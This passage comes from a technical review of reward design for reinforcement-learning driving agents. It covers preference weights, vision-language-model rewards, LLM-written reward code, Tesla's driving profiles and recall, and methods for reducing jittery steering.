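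However, the agent did not drive well. It completed 57% of its routes on average and had a driving score of 42 out of 100, even though the researchers ignored traffic lights. They averaged each agent's collision rates over 540 preference vectors, so a dangerous setting could go unnoticed. The fixed first term does not rule out such a setting. With full weight on speed, the agent earns up to 1.75 points every tenth of a second at the target speed, while the listed penalties for a collision and for ending the drive are 5 points each. A few more tenths of a second at that speed can therefore offset those penalties, and the main deterrent is losing the points from the rest of the drive.

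A planner that scores candidate trajectories lets engineers choose the weights even later. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a model that proposes 64 trajectories from camera images and predicts six sub-scores for each: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, time to collision, progress and comfort. Changing the weights in the formula that combines the sub-scores changes which trajectory the car follows, without retraining the network.

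Keeping the sub-scores separate also improved the planner. In one NAVSIM comparison, it scored 90.0 when predicting six sub-scores and 88.2 when predicting only the total. Unlike reward conditioning, however, reweighting can only select among the 64 candidate trajectories. If all of them brake late, changing the comfort weight cannot make the car brake early.

*Adaptive Autopilot* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2024) replaced continuous weights with three style classes and put the safety limit outside the reward. It used highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, and considered only cars following another car in the same lane. Rules labelled each moment of driving by the time gap the driver seemed to be aiming for: 1 second or less was aggressive, about 1.5 seconds normal, and 1.8 seconds or more conservative. For each class, a neural network learned to predict the driver's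 acceleration. A reinforcement learning agent then earned reward for matching the prediction and changing its acceleration smoothly, subject to a constraint that the gap should not fall below 1 second. The constraint's multiplier worked like the one described in the section on hard limits.

The constraint kept the aggressive agent from imitating human drivers as closely as the other two agents did. The typical difference between the agent's acceleration and the predicted human acceleration was 0.013 m/s² for the conservative style, 0.043 for the normal one and 0.282 for the aggressive one. The conservative and normal agents rarely came near the limit. The drivers the aggressive agent imitated often followed less than a second behind the car ahead, and without the constraint the agent copied their unsafe gaps.

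Of these designs, this one comes closest to separating style from safety. But the constraint applies to an average, and in the test drives the agent began braking only once the gap was too short. The 1-second minimum is also a choice, and at 20 m/s it allows a gap of 20 metres, less than half the 43 metres in the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example.

The rules assign a style class to each moment rather than to each driver. Drivers were braking in 85% of the conservative moments and accelerating in 73% of the aggressive ones, so a driver who closes a gap and then opens it again contributes to both classes. The three agents may therefore differ partly because they learned from different phases of the same drives.

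### Does a weight mean what its name says?

In the motorway study, "aggressive" means following closely. In the CARLA study, it means accelerating strongly and turning fast, with no term for the distance to other cars. At the T-junction, the aggressive setting made the car turn the corner sharply while losing speed. The "comfort" setting there made the car slower as well as smoother, because the reward penalises changes in speed and steering, and a slow car needs fewer of them.

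A weight's effect also depends on the other weights. DrivoR's scoring formula, for example, has the same form as NAVSIM's. The formula raises each of the first three sub-scores to a power, multiplies them together, and multiplies the result by a weighted average of the other three. Kirby and colleagues tuned a second set of weights for the harder second version of NAVSIM.

| Sub-score | Role in the formula | Original weight | Tuned weight |
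|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Power | 1 | 10 |
| On drivable area | Power | 1 | 13 |
| Right direction | Power | 0 | 6 |
| Time to collision | Average | 5 | 14 |
| Progress | Average | 5 | 15 |
| Comfort | Average | 2 | 2 |

The tuned planner made less progress even though the progress weight tripled, and it scored better on comfort even though comfort's share of the average fell from 17% to 6%. The powers probably explain much of this. For example, if a slow trajectory scores 0.99 for avoiding collisions and 0.6 for progress, a fast one scores 0.95 and 0.9, and both score 1 for everything else, the original weights give the slow trajectory 0.83 and the fast one 0.91. With the tuned weights, the slow one gets 0.73 and the fast one 0.57, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. The two planners may also have differed in training, since Kirby and colleagues trained the final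 models for one benchmark longer than those for the other.

Some weights stop having any effect beyond a certain point. In Gigaflow, red lights last at most ten seconds. Discounting over that time reduces the value of later goals by about 3%, and those goals are worth at most 4 points, so an agent loses no more than about 0.13 points by waiting. On this rough estimate, any red-light weight above 0.13 makes waiting the better choice, and most of the range from 0 to 1 should produce the same behaviour. At a 90-second light, an agent could lose slightly more than 1 point by waiting, so even the highest weight might not be enough to make it wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept the lights short for this reason. They found that their agents still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks, probably because the policy reacts to what it observes and had never learned that a long wait was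 possible.

Gigaflow's comfort term applies only when acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² or jerk exceeds 5 m/s³. A passenger who dislikes acceleration above 1 m/s² cannot get a gentler ride by raising the comfort weight, because the term does not distinguish 1 m/s² from 2.9 m/s².

The effect of a weight can also depend on the length of the time step. Gigaflow's published formulas multiply the lane penalties by the step length but apply the comfort penalty once per step. Training used 0.3-second steps. If a designer retrained the policy with the 0.066-second steps of the long test and kept the same weights, the total penalty for a second of hard braking would be about 4.5 times as large, while the penalty for a second off-centre would stay the same. The same comfort weight would then produce a different driving style.

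The most serious interaction is between comfort and safety. For a Gigaflow agent with the maximum collision weight of 3, travelling at 20 m/s, the penalty for a collision is 5 points. An emergency stop at 5 m/s² takes four seconds, or about 13 steps, and with a comfort weight of 0.1 the penalty for acceleration alone is about 1.3 points. Leaving aside the other terms, the stop is worthwhile only if the crash it prevents is at least 27% likely. Halving the comfort weight halves that threshold to about 13%. An agent that sees the danger early can brake gently and avoid the comfort penalty, so the difference matters only when the risk appears late, which is when a passenger most needs the safety limit to hold. A designer could remove the conflict by suspending the comfort term during emergencies, or by leaving emergency braking to a filter.

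Some preferences do not fit a fixed set of weights. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes three invented passengers for testing a controller that adapts to its user. Alice cares only about speed. Bob trades off speed, acceleration and motion sickness at constant rates, with each extra point on a sickness scale cancelling the benefit of an extra 4 m/s. Zoey's satisfaction changes abruptly when her motion sickness crosses a threshold, which tests whether a smooth weighted objective can follow such a preference. A fixed sickness weight suits her badly because a low one can let her sickness cross the threshold, while a high one slows the car even when she feels well.

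### The styles that passengers prefer

A natural way to choose the weights is to copy the passenger's own driving. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) reports that earlier studies agree on the benefits of a car that mimics its driver's style, such as greater comfort, but that few of these studies examined whether the benefits depend on the driver's trust in automation or on conditions such as the weather.

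Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode as passengers in four simulated cars: one that replayed their own driving, one that replayed another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving. The researchers measured how defensive each style was from features such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns.

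On average, the participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, but most thought the style they preferred was their own. On each of the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they considered closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% had misidentified their own style. The correlation was 0.86 between preferred and perceived style, but only 0.40 between perceived and actual style.

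The difference between preferred and actual style was significant on only two of the four tasks. In one of the other two, changing lanes around a slowing car, several participants had driven more defensively than any of the other cars they were offered. One of them, riding with a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left too much room. The study was small, the simulator did not move, and the main statistical test treated several choices by the same person as independent. The study is better evidence that people misjudge their own style than that they always want a more cautious one.

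*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator study of where a car positions itself within the lane, supports the same conclusion. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. Participants tended to give their own style mediocre ratings without recognising it. These findings are consistent with the earlier studies that Delmas and colleagues describe if people like a car that drives the way they think they drive.

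Weights fitted to a person's driving may therefore describe the wrong style. Asking people to compare rides seems more promising, but their answers will also vary with the situation. Basu and colleagues found that the gap between preferred and actual style changed significantly from task to task. A fixed lane-position weight cannot capture a preference for the car to move over when a vehicle approaches and return to the centre afterwards. Passengers also judge a style as a whole. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* explains that they form expectations from many cues together, including speed, following distance, overtaking and responses to hazards. A menu with one setting for each reward term may therefore be harder to use than a few well-tested profiles.

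### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla already sells such profiles, and one of them led to a recall. In October 2021, the company gave users of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, a choice between Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla warned that the Assertive profile might make rolling stops, passing a stop sign slowly without stopping. Tesla has not described these profiles as reward weights, and they may work quite differently, but the same boundary between style and safety applies.

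Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the feature worked. The car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. The report gives the reason that the feature could increase the risk of collision, although Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries it had caused.

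Tesla's engineers had allowed the rolling stop only under certain conditions, much as a designer might allow a car to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van. But traffic law has no exception for an empty junction, and the conditions were only as reliable as the car's ability to detect a cyclist. Many human drivers make rolling stops, so the person who selected the feature may well have seen it as a matter of style, but the people crossing the junction had no say in the choice.

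In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing Hurry profile. NHTSA asked the company for information about it and stressed that the human driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. That month, the agency also opened investigation PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven against traffic. The investigation concerns the whole system, not a particular profile.

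## Rewards based on the meaning of a traffic scene

A semantic incentive depends on what a traffic scene means, whereas most of the terms discussed so far measure distances, speeds and positions. Suppose a ball rolls across a street 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The ball will be gone before the car arrives, so a geometric reward includes no penalty for driving on, and braking would only reduce progress and comfort. A careful driver brakes anyway, because a child may be running after the ball.

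If a child appears one second after the ball, a car that kept its speed is 16 metres away and needs about 19 metres to stop, assuming it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². A car that began braking at 4 m/s² when the ball appeared is 18 metres away and needs only about 11 metres.

An ordinary collision penalty could also teach the agent to be cautious when a ball appears, provided that the agent can see the ball and that children in the simulator often run after balls. Few simulators include such events. A semantic incentive applies as soon as the ball appears, before any collision, which makes it a kind of shaping reward. Writing such incentives by hand would require separate rules for balls, buses at stops and many other cases, so recent work relies on models trained on images and text.

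### Scoring a picture against a sentence

CLIP, the vision-language model behind most of these rewards, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each converts its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Training on captioned images brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and moves mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards, the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v measures how well a picture fits a sentence:

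sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A simple reward compares the current image with a description of a good situation and a description of a bad one:

R = ½ sim(image, good text) − ½ sim(image, bad text)

For example, if an image has a similarity of 0.40 to the good text and 0.10 to the bad text, the reward is 0.15. If the car then comes upon a crash and the similarities change to 0.20 and 0.36, the reward falls to −0.08.

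*LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a text goal such as "drive safely" is too ambiguous to score. A description of an undesired event such as a collision is more concrete, so *LORD* rewards the agent only for images that do not resemble that event.

### DriveVLM-RL

*DriveVLM-RL* combines two such scores. The static score compares an overhead view of the traffic with two fixed sentences, "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road."

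For the dynamic score, a small detector checks the front-camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds any, a larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, describes the risk from the last few frames, for example "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead." CLIP then scores the camera image against that sentence and the good one. If the detector finds none of these, the dynamic score is 0.

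The reward function calculates a desired speed from the two scores. It adds them, limits the sum to between −0.1 and 0.2, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by the maximum speed. The example below uses invented scores and a maximum of 30 km/h.

| | Clear road | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Static score | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Dynamic score | 0 | −0.15 |
| Sum | 0.15 | −0.02 |
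| Rescaled | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Desired speed | 25 km/h | 8 km/h |

The agent's reward is the product of four factors, each between 0 and 1, for speed, lane centring, heading angle and stability. The speed factor is 1 minus the difference between actual and desired speed as a fraction of the maximum speed. A car that continues towards the pedestrian at 25 km/h gets a speed factor of 0.43, while one that slows to the desired 8 km/h gets 1. If the car collides, a large penalty replaces the product.

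Under this design, the agent can earn the full reward in either scene by driving at the desired speed, so it gains nothing from seeking out scenes that score well. But the meaning of the scene affects only the desired speed, so a car still loses reward for moving over to give a cyclist more room. And if the desired speed falls to zero, a stationary car earns the full reward for as long as the scene looks dangerous, much as the Roach agents did at red lights.

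The researchers trained agents in one CARLA town with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, and tested them on ten other routes in the same town. The results in the table are averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Success | Collisions per drive | Speed at impact (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 0.5 | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Hand-written weighted sum | 24.3 | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
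| LORD | 0.4 | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| VLM-RL, with fixed sentences only | 14.4 | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 14.5 | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate, but it beat the weighted sum by only two drives out of 30. The difference in impact speed is larger, although the three runs varied widely. DriveVLM-RL crashed more often than VLM-RL, the same team's earlier system, but at much lower speed, which suggests that the car had begun to brake.

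In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in only 5.8% of drives on average, while a method with a hand-written reward for smooth driving and no language model succeeded in 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL's collisions were still the slowest, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the two other methods tested there.

These results do not show how much the language model contributed, because the comparison does not include a simple hand-written rule that lowers the desired speed whenever the detector finds a person or cyclist nearby. Such a rule might produce much of the same braking.

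The trained agent also has less information than the models that score it. It receives an overhead map, its own speed and controls, and the route ahead, but no camera image. If a pedestrian waiting for a friend and one about to step into the road look the same on the map, the agent cannot learn to treat them differently, even if the reward distinguishes them.

### DriveMind

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) changes the good and bad sentences with the scene. Training starts with fixed prompts such as "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur". At each step, the system compares the embedding of the current overhead image with those of recent images. If the distance to the closest one exceeds a set threshold, a small vision-language model writes a new pair of prompts, one describing the present hazard and the other the ideal outcome. The system reuses this pair until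 the scene changes enough again. The small model learns to write these prompts by training on examples produced by a version of GPT-4.

The reward adds four parts:

- A task reward, such as one for progress along the route.
- A product of factors for speed, lane centring, heading and stability.
- The score for resembling the ideal prompt and not the present one.
- A smaller bonus if a world model predicts that the next image will resemble the ideal prompt.

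The product that Wasif and colleagues describe as a hard safety veto is only one term in a sum. A car that leaves its lane loses that term but can still collect the others, so the product is a limited penalty, not a hard limit.

The researchers compared DriveMind with fourteen other rewards in the CARLA town where they had trained it. The table shows some of these results, along with results for versions of DriveMind that lack one component.

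| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, SAC | 0.4 | 0% |
| Collision penalty only, PPO | 0.4 | 0% |
| LORD | 0.2 | 0% |
| LORD with a bonus for speed | 18.9 | 67% |
| VLM-RL | 19.3 | 93% |
| DriveMind | 19.4 | 97% |
| DriveMind without the prompt score | 17.6 | 67% |
| DriveMind without the product | 0.6 | 0% |

The collision-only reward gives −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A parked car never crashes, so it gets the highest possible return, and the agent barely learned to move. LORD has a similar weakness, because a parked car rarely resembles a collision. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited had the opposite fault, ranking a crash above staying parked.

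The last two rows show that the agent still completed two thirds of its drives without the prompt score, but none without the hand-written factors for speed and position. The prompts improved the agent's driving when combined with those factors, but were not enough on their own to teach it to complete a drive.

DriveMind's lead over VLM-RL is smaller than the variation between its own training runs, so it is unclear whether changing the prompts helps. Traffic may affect the results more than the choice between the two methods. VLM-RL succeeded in 93% of drives here but only 40% in the *DriveVLM-RL* tests, which added pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles to the same town.

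### Language models that write the reward code

A language model can also write the reward function itself, before training or between rounds of training. The result is ordinary code that a simulator can run quickly and an engineer can read. However, the code might not include any reward based on the meaning of the scene, because it can use only the variables that the simulator provides. For example, it cannot reward slowing down for a ball if the simulator has no variable that records the ball.

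In a 2024 project on highway driving, researchers had a language model write reward functions for a simulator, using prompt templates that explained the simulator's code. Measured by success rate in the simulator, these rewards did 22% better on average than rewards designed by human experts. Success rate is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of whether passengers or other drivers would find the driving acceptable.

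*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) uses people as judges because good driving is hard to quantify. A language model writes candidate reward functions in Python, people give feedback on the resulting driving, and an evolutionary procedure keeps the better candidates for the model to refine. The final reward is still a readable formula, whereas other methods fit a reward model directly to people's comparisons of drives.

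The people can therefore reward qualities that no one has put into words, but the language model must still find a formula that captures them. A variant called REvolve-Auto replaces the human feedback with automatic labels. In tests by Wasif and colleagues, agents trained with the human-guided reward succeeded in 83% of drives, and those trained with the automatic one in 63%. In the mixed traffic of *DriveVLM-RL*, both succeeded in 40%, fewer than agents trained with the hand-written weighted sum. Both studies were by rival teams that used REvolve as a baseline, and neither asked people to judge the driving, although REvolve was designed to improve how people rate it.

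Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, give most of the judging to models as well. Their system, OGR, uses several copies of GPT-4o with different roles:

1. A coordinator sets the aim for the next stage of training.
2. Two analysts recommend reward terms and a curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks that usually goes from easy to hard.
3. Two generators turn the recommendations into reward code and a choice of tasks. The system creates five such pairs and trains an agent on each.
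4. A scoring model rates video clips of the five agents, and another model uses these ratings and the collision and success rates to pick the best.

The winning agent continues to the next of five stages. A generator can request a variable that the simulator does not provide, and a human expert decides whether to add it. A variable for a ball could be added to the formula this way, although someone would still have to build a ball detector.

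The final measure is again the success rate, the share of attempts in which the car arrives on time without a collision. Peng and colleagues tested each agent in 100 attempts to overtake in CARLA. AutoReward and LearningFlow are earlier systems that also use language models.

| Method | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 62% |
| Expert's reward and curriculum | 77% |
| AutoReward, first version | 48% |
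| AutoReward, after five revisions | 70% |
| LearningFlow, with generated reward and curriculum | 85% |
| OGR without the coordinator | 89% |
| OGR | 93% |

The written reward explains only part of the gap between 62% and 93%. A curriculum alone raised the expert's result by 15 percentage points. AutoReward, which generates only the reward, started 14 points below the expert and finished 8 above, so testing and revision mattered more than the first draft. OGR also gains from training five agents at each stage and keeping the best.

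The published example of OGR's code contains no semantic incentive. It gives a reward of 100 for reaching the destination and a small reward for progress, and its inputs include speed, acceleration, lane keeping and collisions. The language model used general knowledge about how to design a reward, but the reward it wrote includes nothing about children and balls.

### Errors and delay in the scoring model

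A vision-language model can misread a scene, and it is slow. *DriveVLM-RL* puts the delay at 0.5 to 2 seconds per image, while a car needs a new command every 0.02 to 0.1 seconds. At 14 m/s, a car travels 28 metres on old information during a two-second delay.

The usual solution is to use the model only during training. In DriveVLM-RL, the simulator keeps running while a separate process adds the rewards about once a second, and the finished car runs only the small policy network. This removes the delay on the road and prevents a single misreading from causing a sudden swerve. However, the policy still learns any systematic error in the scores, and the model can no longer help detect new hazards.

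To test the effect of scoring errors, one experiment removed the detector so that the large model scored every frame. Success fell from 57% to 30%. The researchers observed false warnings on empty roads, including one that a vehicle might suddenly appear. The extra scoring also delayed the rewards so much that they no longer matched the current policy, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from errors and how much from delay. Replacing Qwen3-VL with a version half the size cut success from 57% to 43%, while a version twice the size raised it only to 60%. The researchers trained each of these variants only once.

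Real images are harder to interpret than simulated ones. Wasif and colleagues converted 10,000 dashcam frames to overhead views and applied DriveMind's score to them. 77% of the frames had a positive score, compared with 88% in the simulator. They take the similarity of the two score distributions as evidence that the reward transfers to real roads. But the distributions could be similar even if the model gave high scores to the wrong frames. A better test would compare the scores with human ratings of the same frames.

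### Prompts are a specification too

A written prompt can leave things out, just as a reward formula can. *DriveVLM-RL* reports the clearest test of this, an experiment that removed all collision penalties and no longer ended the drive when the agent hit a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist). VLM-RL's fixed prompt describes a collision between two cars. Its agent was the best of three at avoiding cars but hit vulnerable road users 608 times during training, compared with 556 times for an agent with a hand-written reward for smooth driving and 476 times for DriveVLM-RL's agent.

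Describing pedestrians and cyclists therefore seems to help, although the results varied a lot between runs. Of the final 100 training drives, 27% still included a collision with a vulnerable road user, so the paper's conclusion that the agent learned safety from meaning alone is too strong.

A model that writes a description of each scene can mention a cyclist in one and a pedestrian in the next, but designers still decide what it may mention. DriveVLM-RL gives Qwen3-VL ten descriptions and tells it to copy one. They cover cyclists, pedestrians, motorcycles, animals, construction zones, obstacles and a clear road, but none describes a school, an ambulance or a child who may follow a ball.

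The ball would not trigger the large model, because the detector can recognise sports balls but they are not on the list of objects that prompt a closer look. The detector would respond to the child once the child was visible, but by then a geometric term might respond as well. DriveMind has no such list, but it writes new prompts only when the overhead image changes enough, and a ball changes a picture of a whole street very little. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed threshold may miss hazards that develop slowly.

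### Agents that learn to satisfy the scorer

The near-stationary agents trained with LORD earned good scores without learning to drive, because they never produced an image that looked like a crash. Adding a bonus for speed got the agent moving, but it still failed on a third of its drives.

Both systems try to prevent this by combining the scores with factors for speed and lane position. DriveMind's results support this approach, because its agent averaged 0.6 km/h without those factors. The equivalent test in *DriveVLM-RL* is less clear. The paper reports that the agent could maximise the semantic score by staying almost stationary, but the agent's average speed in the test was 14.0 km/h, nearly the same as the full system's. The outcomes of the drives did change, with a success rate of 40% and an average impact speed of 9.5 km/h.

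All these studies measure collisions and arrivals separately from the reward, which exposes the crudest forms of this behaviour. Subtler forms could go unnoticed, such as an agent slowing down only for objects the scorer recognises. A direct test would present the trained agent with pairs of scenes that have identical distances and speeds and differ only in meaning, such as a ball crossing a street in one scene and a plastic bag crossing it in the other.

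## Jittery steering

A driving agent can stay in its lane, reach its destination and still twitch the steering several times a second. The semantic scores in the previous section would miss this fault, because they are based on a picture of the scene, which twitching barely changes. Passengers feel the twitching, though, and it adds wear to a real car's steering.

Jerk comes closest to measuring what a passenger feels. The steering rate is how fast the front wheels turn, in degrees per second. A steering reversal is a switch from turning the wheels one way to turning them the other. Counting reversals distinguishes jitter from a single quick turn, which can have the same peak jerk.

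### A weave within the comfort limit

This example is an illustration, not a measurement. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles (the wheelbase, L) drives along a straight road at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. Every 0.1 seconds the agent switches the front wheels between 2 degrees left and 2 degrees right. If the tyres do not slip, the lateral acceleration is

v² tan δ / L = 15² × 0.0349 / 2.8 ≈ 2.8 m/s²,

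where v is the speed and δ the steering angle.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration | 2.8 m/s², alternately left and right |
| Jerk | 5.6 m/s² in 0.1 s, or 56 m/s³ |
| Steering rate | 40 degrees per second |
| Steering reversals | 10 per second |
| Sideways movement | Under 1 cm |

The comfort term in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* penalises only acceleration above 3 m/s², so it would not penalise this weave. Gigaflow's comfort term also has a jerk threshold of 5 m/s³, which the weave exceeds, but the penalty is the same at 6 m/s³ as at 56. The first worked example deducted 0.05 points per unit of jerk, so its agent would lose 2.8 points a second by weaving, more than the 1.5 it earned for progress at this speed. The lane-offset term would deduct less than 0.002.

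### Why trained policies jitter

Steering often jitters because the reward doesn't penalize changes in the command. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a toy task in which an agent sees its distance from a target and chooses how far to move. The best move equals the distance. The task has no noise or complicated physics, yet the agents learned nearly on-off control and oscillated around the target. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents that learn this behavior early in training cannot unlearn it. They also found that networks are more prone to jitter when they issue commands much faster than the machine can respond.

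A coarse set of actions can force a car to weave. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres needs a steering angle of 1 degree to follow a bend with a radius of 160 metres. If the agent can choose only 0 or 2 degrees, it has to alternate between them. The sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so 2 degrees of steering produces 0.3 m/s² at 5 m/s but 11 m/s² at 30 m/s. Agents trained on the map of Tartu could not keep the car aligned with the road until they had finer steering angles.

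Exploration is another possible source of jitter. If the trained car still samples its commands at random, as it did in training, successive commands will differ for no reason. Training may also include a small bonus for random choices, as Gigaflow's did, which encourages jitter if jitter doesn't lower the rest of the reward. But training a random policy doesn't always lead to jittery control. Mysore and colleagues found that PPO and soft actor-critic, which both train random policies, seemed to produce smoother control than two algorithms that train deterministic ones.

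Noisy observations cause more jitter when the policy steers sharply in response to small errors. Suppose an agent steers 10 degrees for every metre it is off centre. If its measured position jumps 10 cm to either side, the wheels swing 1 degree each way, which produces half the jerk of the weave above. A strong lane-centre term encourages this because it makes even a few centimetres worth correcting. If the car also responds late, the agent can overshoot the centre and have to steer back, even with perfect measurements.

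A designer can separate these causes by removing them one at a time. If the jitter stops when the car always takes the most probable command, random sampling was the cause. If it stops when the simulator supplies exact positions, the cause was noise. If it continues in both tests, the cause is probably the reward or the action set.

### Jitter in recent policies

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, measured how harshly agents drive when comfort plays no part in training. They used PufferDrive, the simulator behind the Tartu study, with recorded Waymo scenes and simple rewards for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. The agents succeeded in 98.7% of cases, but on far more than a quarter of time steps they exceeded comfort limits based on the extremes of human driving. Most violations involved lateral jerk, and the worst jerk was about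 46 times the limit. According to the paper, the agents used abrupt, last-second manoeuvres to avoid collisions, so their safety scores partly reflect what the simulator allows.

Gigaflow's reward does penalise harsh motion. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a comfort score of 96.4 out of 100 on nuPlan, compared with 94.8 for a leading planner that combines rules with learning. The two studies use different limits and count violations differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

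### What passengers feel

To penalise discomfort, a designer has to know which motions cause it, but published thresholds vary widely. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reviews several. Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport put the limit of acceptable jerk at about 2.9 m/s³, while Förstberg found that half of passengers on Swedish trains were uncomfortable at a lateral jerk of 0.6 m/s³.

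Some of the variation comes from how researchers process their recordings. Feng and colleagues reported that 99% of jerks in everyday driving were below 2.6 m/s³, but they had first averaged the acceleration over one second. The weave in the example swings back and forth five times in that second, so the averaging would remove almost all of it. An engineer who smoothed a trained agent's recordings the same way could conclude that a very jittery car was comfortable.

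De Winkel and colleagues put 23 people in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and had them rate 136 short pulses of motion. Discomfort rose with acceleration, as expected, but higher jerk made a pulse more comfortable. At a given peak acceleration, a pulse with more jerk is also shorter, and people apparently minded a brief push less than a long one.

This result counts against a reward that treats jerk as the only measure of comfort, but it does not mean the weaving is acceptable. The participants felt one pulse at a time, with a peak jerk of at most 15 m/s³, whereas a jittery car shakes its passengers for the whole journey, and long exposure to vibration itself causes discomfort.

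Sideways motion seems to deserve particular attention. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 24 people rate three automated driving styles in a simulator. Lateral and rotational motion clearly affected their comfort, while acceleration and braking had a less prominent effect.

### Penalties in the reward

The obvious remedy is a reward term for smooth steering, but it has to target the right quantity. Abouelazm and colleagues found that papers on steering smoothness penalise either large steering angles or counter-steering. Penalising large angles would discourage every tight turn but hardly affect a 2-degree weave. A counter-steering penalty would apply to the weave, but also whenever a car straightened up after changing lanes.

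Penalising jerk or the difference between successive commands is more precise, but the agent must then be able to observe its previous command. Otherwise the same command in what looks like the same situation will sometimes be penalised and sometimes not, and the agent cannot learn why.

The weight is also hard to set, because the jitter continues if it is too low and the agent reacts sluggishly if it is too high. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that smoothness penalties in the reward made the robots follow their target movements more conservatively. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also object that a smoothness term, like any finite penalty, still allows the agent to move harshly when the reward for doing so is large enough. That freedom is useful in an emergency, but a high weight can remove much of it, as in the earlier emergency-stop example.

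### Smoothing the policy directly

Mysore and colleagues left the reward alone and changed the training objective instead. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximises

J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖,

where J is the ordinary objective and π(s) is the command the policy gives in state s. The first penalty, for temporal smoothness, compares the commands at successive steps. The second, for spatial smoothness, compares the command in the actual state with the command in s̄, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each.

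A reward penalty affects the policy only through the critic's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The CAPS terms depend only on the policy's own outputs, so the training algorithm can calculate exactly how to change the network to reduce them.

The main test used a real quadrotor drone that had to follow a pilot's commands. Neuroflight, the earlier system in the comparison, used a heavily engineered reward to encourage smooth control. The jitter score gives more weight to faster oscillations.

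| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Jitter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight, best agent | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the jitter score by 96% and the current by almost 80%, but raised the tracking error by about 80%. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. A similar loss of precision in a car might not matter on an empty road but could be dangerous when passing a cyclist.

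Both terms rest on assumptions that can fail in traffic. The temporal term assumes that the right command changes little from one step to the next, which is untrue when a pedestrian steps out. The spatial term assumes that similar situations call for similar commands, but the right command can differ between a pedestrian on the kerb and one half a metre away in the road.

CAPS has since become a standard point of comparison. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) used it on a small car that steers by camera, and *DAMPER* (2026) compares itself against CAPS and four other smoothing methods. CAPS is no longer the strongest, however. In *Athena-WBC*, it produced less high-frequency motion than a reference controller on only 584 of 4,319 movement clips, while its successor, Grad-CAPS, did so on most of them. But CAPS improved tracking the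 most.

Engineers often smooth a jittery signal with a filter, such as a moving average. Adding one after training is risky because the network has learned how the machine responds to unfiltered commands and may overcompensate when that response changes. When Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a well-trained agent in their toy task, some caused overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control.

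### Steering through rates and jerk

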